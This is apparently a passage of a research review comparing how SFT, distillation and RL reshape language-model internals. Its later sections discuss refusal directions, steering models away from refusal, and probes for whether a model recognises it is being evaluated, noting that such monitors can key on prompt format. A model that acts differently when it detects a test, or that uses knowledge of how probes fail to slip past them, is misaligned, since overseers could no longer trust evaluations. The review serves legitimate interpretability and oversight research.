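Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, ran a better-matched comparison. They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The SFT copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while the RL copy was trained using GRPO, with feedback only on whether its final answers were correct. Both runs updated all the weights and went through the problems once.

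SFT and RL improved Qwen2.5-7B's math performance about equally. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 40.0 to 69.2 with SFT and 71.4 with RL. But on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its score fell from 77.6 to 30.1 with SFT and only to 76.1 with RL.

To find the internal differences, Shi and colleagues trained crosscoders on each trained model and its base. They scored each feature by its normalized relative norm (NRN), a ratio that Baek and Tegmark had used for distilled models. The NRN divides the length of the feature's direction in the trained model by the sum of its lengths in both models. Length here is the sum of the absolute values of the direction's entries. Shared features therefore score about 0.5, and a score of 0.8 means that the direction is four times as long in the trained model as in the base.

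Most features scored close to 0.5 after either method. SFT also produced many features above 0.8 and a noticeable number near 0, while RL produced few at either extreme. The pattern was similar in all three models. Shi and colleagues then trained a single crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL versions, which avoids comparing features from separate dictionaries. In both Qwen models, the crosscoder again attributed many more features to SFT than to RL.

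This is good evidence that these SFT runs changed the middle of the network more than the RL runs did. It can't show whether the methods change different depths, because every crosscoder used only the middle layer of its model. If RL makes its largest changes near the output, as Du and colleagues found, these crosscoders would miss most of them. The crosscoders also used a length penalty, which can make a strengthened feature look new.

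The strength of training is another possible explanation. The learning rate was 0.00005 for SFT and 0.000001 for RL, a ratio of 50 to 1. (Park and colleagues used a ratio of 40 to 1 for their main Qwen comparison.) The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of imitation from the effect of larger updates, though it may reflect normal practice, since developers often use lower learning rates in RL. Nie's two SFT runs, one gentle and one deliberately harsh, had very different effects on forgetting despite using the same method.

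Shi and colleagues also compared checkpoints over the course of training and found that the 50 features most specific to the SFT model overlapped heavily between checkpoints, while the RL features kept changing until late in training. This resembles the stable SFT heads and changing GRPO heads in *Thinking Sparks!*, but the overlap is hard to interpret because each checkpoint had its own crosscoder with its own numbering of features.

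### Features that seem to carry RL's benefits

RL on mathematics improved several other abilities, and Shi and colleagues searched for the features responsible. They chose features that were more active in the RL model on questions it answered correctly and the base model got wrong. Fifty features met this criterion on all five general benchmarks in the 4-billion-parameter model, and 16 did in the 7-billion-parameter model.

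Setting these features to zero made the RL models lose 14% to 46% of their correct answers on the selected questions. Raising them to a fixed high value in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of their errors.

The way the questions were chosen makes both numbers look better than they should. The base model had failed on every selected question, so any disturbance could only improve its score. An intervention that just made it guess at random on a four-option test would get 25% right. The RL model had answered every question correctly, so its score could only fall. Steering equally strongly along random features would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen features. The results are consistent with RL strengthening features the base model already has, but they don't show where in the network this happens.

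### RL runs can differ widely from one another

RL runs can change a network by very different amounts. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tracked the average direction of the activations for individual concepts during two RL runs. One used PPO, an RL algorithm related to GRPO, to train the vision-language model Qwen2-VL to answer questions about images. The other used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 GSM8K problems.

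In the PPO run, the concept directions turned by about 13 degrees in the last layer (a cosine distance of 0.026) and hardly moved at the four earlier layers that Tang and colleagues measured. In the GRPO run, the average rotation stayed below about 0.2 degrees at every measured layer. The models, tasks and concepts all differed, so the two runs don't show what caused the difference in rotation. The GRPO run also raised accuracy only from 51.2% to 53.6%, which suggests it changed the model little overall.

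Tang and colleagues did find a few larger changes under GRPO. For 7 of the 18 mathematical concepts, the activations at the last layer became noticeably more or less spread out. The clearest case was the word "minute", whose spread fell from 0.711 to 0.594. But they defined spread as the largest distance of any sample from the average direction and used only 50 samples per concept, so one or two unusual sentences could produce the whole change. When they checked the method by ignoring the most distant 5% of samples, the spread fell by 17% to 29%, more than the 16% drop for "minute" during training.

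Neither run had an SFT counterpart, but they still give a reason not to treat one GRPO run as typical of RL, especially in a comparison where the methods may differ less than the runs do.

### Rebuilding a trained model from its base

Another way to compare the methods is to measure how much of a trained model's improvement can be reproduced by steering its base model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* for nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models came from RL, four from distillation, and one from SFT followed by RL.

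They first trained a very small SAE on a reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Its 5 to 15 features served as categories of reasoning, such as planning a step, doing a calculation or checking a result. For each category, they then trained a steering vector to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token.

The resulting hybrid generates text with the base model while the reasoning model runs alongside. When the two agree on the next token, the hybrid uses it unchanged. When they disagree, the SAE identifies the reasoning model's current category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model:

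h → h + α(h, c) · v_c

where c is the category, v_c is its vector, and a small network chooses the strength α. The reasoning model thus decides when to steer and towards what, but the base model still has to write the solution. The share of the improvement that this recovers is

recovery = (hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning model score − base score)

Venhoff and colleagues report recovery of about 76% for the RL models and 11% for the distilled ones. The 76% is an average over three mathematics tests, but the 11% matches an average over only two of them. Over all three, the distilled models average about 8% in the paper's table, so the contrast is slightly larger than reported.

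Many of the pairs have different base models. The three that start from the same one, Qwen2.5-32B, give the fairest comparison. Each cell shows the scores of the base, hybrid and reasoning models.

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 69.5, 95.5, 97.2 | 61.1, 81.8, 95.8 |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT on R1's text | 69.4, 78.4, 97.6 | 61.0, 66.4, 97.5 |
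| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 69.7, 77.9, 97.9 | 60.9, 66.3, 98.3 |

The three reasoning models score almost equally, but steering reproduces much more of the RL model's improvement than of the other two's. QwQ behaves like the distilled model even though its training ended with RL. The effects of an earlier SFT stage can apparently persist through RL, so a model's last training method is a poor predictor of its internals.

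Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, whereas distillation teaches new skills. Their controls show the specific vectors matter. For the two RL pairs they tested, choosing categories at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model worse.

The low recovery for distilled models is harder to interpret. The paper acknowledges that its vectors may not capture what distillation changed. Distilled models differ more in style from the base model, and the hybrids needed steering at 12% to 24% of tokens, compared with 5% to 12% for the RL pairs. A dozen vectors may be too few to reproduce a new style, even if distillation added no new skills.

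Differences in the prompts could also inflate recovery for the RL models. Venhoff and colleagues gave the base models a bare question but told the reasoning models to work step by step. Part of the gap between them may therefore come from the missing instruction, and steering towards a planning category could easily make up for that. Du and colleagues found that a better prompt alone could nearly match RL on GSM8K.

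Venhoff and colleagues steered every base model at a relative depth of about 0.37, so the hybrids also can't show whether the methods differ in depth. If behaviours learned through distillation respond better to steering at another depth, using this fixed depth would lower recovery for the distilled models. Repeating the experiment at several layers would test this.

### The critical layers for mathematics stay the same

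Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, tested directly which layers matter and found no difference between the methods. They disabled one layer at a time in base, instruction-tuned, distilled and RL versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then measured accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500. To disable a layer, they set its attention and MLP weights to zero, so that the residual stream passed through almost unchanged.

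In the Qwen models, disabling layer 23 of 28 did the most damage, apart from layers at the very start of the network. In the Llama models, the critical layers were 15 and 18 of 32. Disabling a critical layer reduced accuracy by 60% to 80%. The same layers were critical before and after every kind of post-training, and at all five difficulty levels of MATH500.

DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics. Layer 23 therefore stayed important through that stage too, which strengthens the result. The result also agrees with the layer-removal experiment in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, where the overall pattern changed little between Llama and its distilled version.

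It is less clear what the critical layers do. Nepal and colleagues describe them as specialized for mathematical reasoning, partly because disabling any layer other than the earliest lowered TriviaQA scores by at most 10% to 30%. But the same minor damage could make a layer look critical for mathematics and unimportant for trivia, because mathematics answers are longer and errors accumulate. If disabling a layer causes errors in 2% of steps, a 50-step solution is right only 36% of the time, while a one-step answer is right 98% of the time.

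The paper's sample answers suggest a narrower role for the layers. Without layer 23, the Qwen base model planned a reading-speed problem correctly and explained each step fluently, but calculated 120 ÷ 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, the Llama base model calculated 20 ÷ 8 as 4. These layers may be needed for accurate arithmetic, while other layers determine the approach. Two examples aren't enough to establish this, but researchers could test it by scoring plans and calculations separately.

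### How stable layers can contain new heads

Stable critical layers are compatible with the new heads and features because the experiments measure different things. Disabling a layer removes everything it does, including whatever it learned in pretraining. The circuit and crosscoder studies measure differences between two models, which can be small compared with a layer's total contribution.

Suppose a base model scores 50%. Disabling layer 23 lowers this to 10%, and disabling layer 12 lowers it to 47%. RL then adds a head at layer 12 that makes the model check its answers, and its score rises to 56%. (All the numbers are invented.)

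| Layer disabled | Points lost before RL | Points lost after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 23 | 40 | 45 |

Layer 23 is still by far the most important, although the only new component is at layer 12. Comparing the two models' heads would reveal this change, but identifying the most important layer in each model would not.

A new head may leave even less trace if other heads can perform the same function. This could explain why the larger distilled model's AIME score in *Thinking Sparks!* didn't fall when the new heads were removed. Post-training can also change how often a model uses an existing skill without changing the layers that carry it out. Results from Venhoff and colleagues suggest that RL does this. For example, a base model and its RL version could use the same layer for arithmetic, but the RL version might calculate more often.

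A monitor usually needs to detect that decision, and the location of the critical layers for arithmetic is weak evidence of where the decision forms. The same caution applies to refusals, which researchers have also studied in matched training experiments.

### What each study can say about depth

| Study | Starting models | Methods | Tool | Depth finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Distillation (Qwen only), SFT, GRPO | Edge attribution patching | Different depths in Qwen; early to middle layers for both SFT and GRPO in Llama |
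| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SFT, GRPO | Crosscoders | None, because they used only the middle layer; SFT produced more model-specific features |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-1.5B | PPO, GRPO | Direction and spread of concept activations | Largest rotation in the last layer under PPO; almost no average rotation under GRPO |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B, Llama-3.1-8B | RL, distillation, SFT followed by RL | Steering the base model | None, because they fixed the relative depth at about 0.37; recovery was much higher for RL |
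| Nepal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction tuning, distillation, RL | Disabling one layer at a time | Same critical layers before and after every method |

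## Does the training method change where refusals and other safety-relevant decisions form?

Developers often want monitors to detect decisions such as refusing a request, calling a tool or treating a conversation as a test. For refusal, one study trained the same models with several methods and compared the layers involved. The evidence on the other decisions comes from successive checkpoints of one model, or from models that differ in much more than their training method.

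### Refusal under three training methods

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways:

- ordinary SFT
- SFT on responses that begin by reasoning about whether the request is harmful
- ORPO, the variant of preference optimization that adds a preference term to an SFT loss

All the runs used the same learning rate and made three passes through their data, which removes a confound that affects most comparisons of SFT with RL. Their training prompts differed, though. Both SFT versions used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts, apparently all from the safety dataset. That may be why ORPO did best against adversarially worded harmful requests. In Llama, the share of these requests that got a harmful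 answer fell from 55.5% to 21.8% after ORPO, compared with 47.8% after SFT and 45.3% after SFT with reasoning.

The Qwen model also had a different starting point, because it had probably already gone through post-training. The paper calls all three starting models base models, but its Qwen3-8B had a thinking mode and refused 17.2% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 6.0% for Llama and 0.4% for Gemma.

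To see where refusal shows up, Nguyen and colleagues took 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and calculated the difference between the mean activations at each layer. Activations grow with depth, so they divided the length of this refusal direction by the average length of the activations:

size(l) = ‖mean of h over harmful prompts − mean of h over harmless prompts‖ / average ‖h‖

The table shows the layers where the refusal direction was largest.

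| Model | Layers | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 22–27 | Gradual rise, no sharp peak | 22–27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 22–30 | Gradual rise, largest at 31–35 | 22–30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 27–31 | 24–26 and 36–37 | Late layers |

In Llama and Qwen, SFT and ORPO gave peaks at the same depths, roughly 60% to 85% of the way through the network. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were also closer to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning.

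ORPO's loss contains an SFT loss, so some similarity between the two methods is expected. The two SFT versions used the same loss function and differed only in the text the model learned to write, yet their refusal directions grew differently with depth. So in Llama and Qwen, the content of the training text affected this growth more than ORPO's preference term did.

Timing could explain part of this result. Researchers usually read the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, but a model trained to reason first may not have decided whether to refuse by then. A weak signal at that point would be poor evidence of which layers carry the decision once the model makes it. This explanation fits Gemma and Qwen, which consistently wrote a reasoning block before they answered. It fits Llama less well, because the reasoning-trained Llama often refused direct harmful requests without visible reasoning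 and still showed the gradual rise.

### Causal effects peak late under every method

A large refusal direction doesn't show that a layer affects the decision, so Nguyen and colleagues also used activation patching. They ran a harmful prompt, replaced the activation at one layer with the one from a harmless prompt, and measured

effect(l) = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful)

where L is the difference between the logits of the likeliest refusal token and the likeliest compliance token. An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model responded as it would to the harmless prompt.

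The effect peaked in late layers under all three methods in all three models. However, this measurement is biased towards late layers whatever the training. Replacing the whole vector at the last layer, at the position that produces the answer, copies the harmless prompt's output and gives an effect of 1, because only the output head follows that layer. The depth at which the effect starts to rise is more informative. In Llama, the effect was lowest at layer 12 after both SFT and ORPO, then rose gradually through the later layers. In the reasoning-trained Gemma, it reached a plateau at layer 27 of 42. The five layers with the largest effects were scattered between 27 and 40, as expected on a nearly flat curve.

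The paper calls the layers with the largest refusal direction "recognition" layers and those with the largest causal effect "execution" layers. Given how patching works, the gap between the two is weak evidence that the network detects harm in some layers and produces the refusal in others.

### From attention heads to MLPs

Nguyen and colleagues then patched individual attention heads and MLPs. The table lists the most influential component in each model. A positive number means the component supports refusal, and a negative number means the component suppresses it.

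| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 25 in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | MLP in layer 29, with the effect spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | No clear leader (all +0.24 to +0.47) | MLP in layer 39 (−0.44) | No clear leader (all +0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP in layer 32 | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

In Llama, influence shifted from an attention head to MLPs. Head 25 suppressed refusal under all three methods, but its effect weakened from −0.33 after SFT to −0.20 after SFT with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. Since the same head in the same layer still suppressed refusal, this isn't a move to another depth.

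The shift doesn't generalize well. MLPs already dominated in Qwen after ordinary SFT. In Gemma, ORPO and SFT both spread the effect almost evenly over all the components tested, and only the reasoning version relied mainly on a few MLPs. The MLP with the largest effect in that version worked against refusal.

This experiment can't reveal early components, because the team patched only the five layers with the largest causal effects in each model. The rankings for Gemma were also unstable. When the team resampled the prompts, the new rankings correlated with the original at an average of only 0.45 after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO, compared with 0.93 for the reasoning version. Two runs of the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint with matching settings also gave different refusal decisions on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

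### How well steering worked

To test the two sets of layers, Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction at five layers at once and measured the share of 250 adversarial prompts that still got a harmful answer. The table shows this share before and after steering at the highest strength.

| Model and training | Steering at recognition layers | Steering at execution layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 43.2% to 35.2% | 43.2% to 39.6% |
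| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 36.0% to 17.2% | 38.0% to 32.8% |
| Qwen, SFT | 32.8% to 5.6% | 31.2% to 20.4% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4% to 7.6% | 18.8% to 8.4% |

The paper concludes that steering consistently works better at recognition layers. That holds for the first three rows, but for Qwen after ORPO, steering worked about equally well at both sets of layers.

The comparison also isn't quite fair, because activations grow with depth, so a vector of a given strength changes them proportionally less in the later execution layers. Side effects in Qwen suggest that the recognition layers were steered harder. Steering the SFT version there cut its score on general knowledge questions from 59.0% to 30.0%, while steering at execution layers left the score unchanged.

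The effect of the training method depended heavily on the model. Gemma responded best to steering after SFT with reasoning, but Qwen barely responded to steering after the same training. Qwen's recognition and execution layers were the same (31 to 35), and steering there reduced harmful answers only from 32.4% to 30.8%. After ORPO, Gemma gave so few harmful answers that steering it towards refusal could do little to reduce them further. Steering it away from refusal lowered its refusals of harmless prompts from 31.6% to 20.4%, while harmful answers rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%.

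This kind of steering degraded Llama after every training method. At half the highest strength, its knowledge score fell to zero after SFT and after ORPO, and to 4.0% after SFT with reasoning. Steering a single attention head left Gemma's refusal behaviour nearly unchanged and made Llama repeat itself.

Small differences between these results mean little, because each result comes from a single run. At a strength of zero, steering adds nothing to the activations, yet Qwen's knowledge score after ORPO was 49.5% in one experiment and 57.0% in the other. According to the paper, the steering code can affect a model's performance even at zero strength.

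The study has no RL condition. Nguyen and colleagues excluded methods that train on the model's own output because those methods keep generating new training data, so the conditions would no longer have matched. They also didn't combine preference optimization with reasoning. Many current models learn to refuse through RL or through such combinations, and the effect of this training on depth could differ from that of all three methods tested.

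### Refusal changes more than knowledge or truthfulness

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared refusal with factual knowledge, truthfulness and confidence. (This is a different group from the one that tracked SAE features through an RL run.) Their main comparison covers base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B. The Instruct version is the developer's finished chat model.

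For knowledge, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They patched activations from the true statement into the run on the false one, at every layer and position, and recorded

log( P("TRUE") / P("FALSE") )

This gave a map of where each model stored the relevant fact. In the Llama family, the base model's maps had correlations of about 0.98 or higher with those of both post-trained versions, which is good evidence that factual knowledge stays at roughly the same layers. The correlation could miss small shifts because it includes many places where patching had little effect. Du and colleagues set the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, and individual entries still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

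They also patched activations from one model into another. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but patching in the other direction often failed. Post-training apparently kept the old representations of facts usable and added new ones that the base model couldn't use.

Post-training barely changed the direction that separates true from false statements. The base model's truth direction steered both post-trained versions about as well as their own directions did. Refusal was different, which Du and colleagues tested by removing a refusal direction from the Instruct model's activations at every layer on harmful requests and adding it at one layer on harmless ones.

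| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model. It partly worked in the SFT model, where adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%, but removing it had no effect. The SFT model comes from Tulu 3, a separate public training recipe, and isn't an earlier stage of the Instruct model. So two models that learned to refuse from different data ended up with refusal directions that partly work in each other.

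These results agree with *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, where every method also turned the refusal direction away from the base model's. Neither finding shows that refusal moved to another layer. Du and colleagues took each model's refusal direction from the layer and token position where it was most effective. If those positions differed between models, low similarity between the directions could reflect a change of layer, a rotation within a layer, or both.

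To study confidence, the researchers examined "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which raise or lower the model's confidence without changing which token it ranks first. The base and post-trained models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar weights. These neurons therefore don't explain why post-training changes confidence, and the study did not identify the cause.

### Does a model choose a tool before it reasons?

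When a model refuses, it usually does so in the first few words of its reply, but a reasoning model may write hundreds of words before it acts. In that case, a monitor has to read the right token position as well as the right layer.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, encode the decision whether to call a tool before they start to reason. They trained linear probes on activations from just before the first reasoning token. At layer 20, the probes predicted the eventual decision with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The AUC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and approached 1 by the end.

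They then built a difference-of-means steering vector from the same early activations. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the model's decision, with 100 test cases per entry. When2Call and BFCL are tool-use benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
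| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, but the lowest rate at the strongest setting is 11%. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so the effect is specific to the direction.

The reasoning often adapted to the new decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

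However, Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the vector throughout the prompt and the response, so it affected every reasoning token as well as the early activations. The reversals therefore show that the direction influences the decision, but not that the model had decided before it began to reason.

The results also can't isolate the effect of a post-training method, because Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B differ in developer, size, architecture and pretraining data as well as in post-training. GLM's much lower flip rates on When2Call could come from any of these differences, or from the strength of the steering.

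### How much of the early signal is in the prompt?

Early probes may also score well by detecting cues in the prompt rather than the model's decision. For example, some When2Call prompts list no tools, and many BFCL prompts list tools that don't match the request.

Mendi and Bent (2026) checked for this in a different task in *Why2Speak*. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Before any reasoning, a probe on its activations predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664. A simple classifier given only the conversation's words reached 0.631, a difference within the uncertainty of the two figures. The probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, then rose sharply to 0.976 at the end.

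On this task, most of the early signal was already in the text, although Mendi and Bent found a modest signal beyond it when they used longer, complete conversations. The tool-calling results could still reflect a real early decision, since choosing a tool may be easier than judging when to speak. A text-only classifier on the same prompts would help settle this.

*Why2Speak* also compares the depth at which decisions can be decoded in different training runs. Mendi and Bent probed the starting model and two versions trained with GRPO. One version was rewarded only for correct decisions, while the other also received a bonus when cutting its reasoning short would have changed the decision, to encourage it to rely on its reasoning. Before reasoning, probes at every layer of all three models did little or no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. After reasoning, probe performance levelled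 off by about layer 16 to 20 in all three.

This suggests that RL didn't move the decision to other layers, but the test is weak because the training changed so little. The starting model's average F1 score for speaking and staying silent was 0.536, and the RL versions scored 0.520 and 0.500. In roughly 15 of every 16 groups of sampled answers, every answer got the same reward, so those groups provided no training signal for GRPO. A more aggressive run had far more usable groups but scored no higher, and the depth comparison doesn't include it. Also, a probe applied at the end of the reasoning may only detect the conclusion the model has already written.

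SFT had a much clearer effect, but on timing rather than depth. Mendi and Bent trained another version to output only the decision. With reasoning turned off, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted this model's decision with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text alone. The model has to state its decision in the next token, so its activations at the end of the prompt must already contain it. When they turned reasoning back on, the model's score on the task fell from 0.620 to 0.367. A monitor built for the end of the prompt could work well on one version of a model and miss the decision in another, even at the same layer.

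### Recognizing an evaluation

A model that recognizes a safety test might behave better during the test than in ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tracked the ability to recognize tests through the training stages of Olmo 3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. They studied the base model, the SFT and DPO versions, and the final reasoning model, Think.

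At each layer, they derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested an evaluation or a real user. They then tested how well the direction separated an honesty benchmark from real conversations. The two were already separable in the base models. The separation improved after SFT and changed little after that.

| Stages compared | Cosine similarity, 7B | Cosine similarity, 32B |
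|---|---|---|
| Base and any later stage | about 0.72 | about 0.83 |
| Any two of SFT, DPO and Think | at least 0.998 | at least 0.998 |

These similarities mean that SFT rotated the direction by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 degrees in the larger one, while preference optimization and the final stage together rotated it by less than 4 degrees. If the SFT and DPO checkpoints belong to the Think line, the final stage is RLVR.

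This is the cleanest stage-by-stage evidence for any of these decisions, but the order of the stages limits what we can conclude from it about the methods. SFT came first, so it also had to teach the model the chat format. Heidari and colleagues measured the direction at the last token of the formatted prompt, so learning the format may explain part of the rotation. DPO or RL might rotate the direction just as much if applied directly to the base model.

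The steering results are less consistent. Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the evaluation side and had a GPT model rate, from 0 to 3, how strongly each response showed awareness of being tested. In the 7B model, the largest effect grew with training and reached about 0.7 in the Think version. In the 32B model, the effect was strongest in the base version, fell after SFT and rose again only in the Think version, to about 0.2. This differs from the abstract, which describes growth at every stage.

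The most responsive layers were scattered in both base models. After SFT, the response narrowed to fewer layers, which stayed stable through the later stages. The evidence is coarse, because the ratings covered only every fourth layer of the 7B model and only layers 22 to 40 of the 32B model.

### Model size and prompt format can shift the peak

The best layer for recognizing an evaluation can vary widely between models for reasons unrelated to the post-training method. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) probed 11 models from three families.

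| Family | Size | Highest AUC | Relative depth of the highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 |
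| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 |

Manek concludes that the signal appears in late layers of small models and early layers of large ones, at least in Qwen and Gemma. The suggested explanation is that larger models recognize the context sooner.

The result for the 14B Qwen model suggests a simpler explanation, because the model's best probe for "evaluation awareness" was in effect a word count. The probe was at a relative depth of 0.02, which is layer 1 of 48. Manek read the vector entering each layer, and the vector entering layer 1 is just the token's embedding, before any attention. The probe score was an average over the prompt's tokens, so at this layer it depended only on which tokens appeared and how often.

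Noise could also move the peaks. With 400 test prompts, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so a fairly flat curve could peak at almost any layer. For either reason, comparing a small distilled model with a larger RL model could show a big difference in depth that neither distillation nor RL caused.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) found that these probes can respond to a prompt's layout instead of its purpose. Standard probes learn to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, and benchmark questions usually follow rigid templates. Devbunova trained such probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rewrote real users' messages as multiple-choice or structured word problems. At layer 24, the probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluations. Rewriting messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe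 was responding to the template.

Training the probe on both formats in both contexts reduced the error to 7.2%. This is encouraging, but the casual "evaluation" prompts all came from a single dialogue dataset, and the probe may have learned to recognize that dataset. A probe that reliably identifies evaluations would need to work on datasets it wasn't trained on.

The format error was between 94.3% and 94.6% at every layer reported, from 8 to 31. A probe that has learned the wrong property can thus look equally good throughout most of the network, so changing its layer wouldn't reveal the problem. The Olmo directions are less prone to this error because they come from prompts with matched wording. But the test of those directions compared benchmark prompts with real chats, so some of the improvement after SFT could come from the model's increased sensitivity to format. Repeating the test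 at each Olmo stage, with both formats in both contexts, would show how much of the improvement is due to format.

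## Does post-training move information, or change how later layers use it?

Experiments that combine parts of a model from before and after training show little sign that information moves to different layers, and clear cases where the model's use of it changed. In some models, though, SFT also changed how the early and middle layers represent the text.

### Comparing a probe with the model's answers

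When a probe finds the right answer in a model's activations but the model answers wrongly, the later layers may still have kept the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the correct answer Z is 0 or 1, and the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The score for answer 1 is then always −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0. Anyone who sees the scores can still work out Z, and the model is wrong when Z is 1 only because the cutoff between the two answers is in the wrong place.

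Laubrock gets around this problem by measuring how the model's answers rank the texts. The task is to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a German text, and each text gets the score

score = log P("AI") − log P("human")

The model's sensitivity is then

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

where the AUC is the chance that an AI text scores higher than a human one, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A d′ of 0 is guessing and a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. In the counterexample the AUC would be 1, so d′ would be at its maximum. A negative d′ means that the answers rank the texts the wrong way round, which no change of cutoff can fix.

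### SFT made judgments of authorship worse

Laubrock tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions on chat messages cut to 25 words, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Probes two-thirds of the way through the network reached a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. The d′ of the models' own answers was mostly close to 0 and often below it. When the prompt was identical, post-training lowered the answers' d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average.

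A classifier given only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so the probes weren't detecting anything very deep. The useful clues also differ between collections, and a probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chats in reverse. A model that applies one fixed rule to every text could therefore do well on one collection and worse than chance on another.

Two of the models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, have public checkpoints from every stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, nearly all of the change came from SFT. OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during SFT and ended at −0.44 after DPO and RL. Apertus fell from +0.43 to −0.04 during SFT and stayed there through three later stages, which included RL and DPO.

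These are changes in small preferences. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so d′ reflects only how it ranked the texts, not a difference in its answers to most of them. The OLMo 2 result is also fragile, because its drop became a rise of 0.18 when the prompt was reworded. The drop in Apertus appeared with all three wordings.

### Stitching points to the early layers

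To find the weights responsible, Laubrock stitched together base and SFT checkpoints of these two models, which both have 32 layers. The table shows d′ on the textbook summaries.

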